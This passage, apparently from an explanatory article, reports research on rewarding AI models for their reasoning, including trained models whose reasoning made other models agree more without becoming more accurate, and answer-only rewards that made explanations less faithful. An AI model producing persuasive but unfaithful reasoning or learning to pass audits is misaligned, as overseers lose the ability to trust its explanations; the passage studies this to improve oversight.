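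Pal and colleagues also trained two small models with reinforcement learning. After training, reasoning from one raised agreement among five other models from 0.11 to 0.39, while their accuracy stayed at about 0.3. Reasoning from the second model raised both agreement and accuracy. This training wasn't aimed at making the reasoning persuasive, so a reward for pleasing explanations might well have a stronger effect.

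The case for training on reasons is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and checking only the answer doesn't reveal this. A developer who looked only at the verdict on the advertisements would have rated o3-mini as highly as o3, although o3-mini never checked the length limit and so would fail on a response that falsely claims to meet it.

Explanations can also become less informative when they are left out of the reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only verdicts, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding human-like reasons as well cut that share to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding only answers made the reasoning less consistent with those answers, and Lee and colleagues found that it reduced sensitivity to the cited evidence.

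The risk depends largely on what the reward measures. Comparing the model's explanation with a human one rewards the model for writing what a person would write. Lee and colleagues propose training models so that changing the cited evidence changes the answer, which would reward a real connection between the evidence and the answer. A supervisor can also keep such a test out of training, so that the model never learns to pass it. For instance, the auditor could change the postcode on an application and see whether the decision changes, regardless of the explanation.
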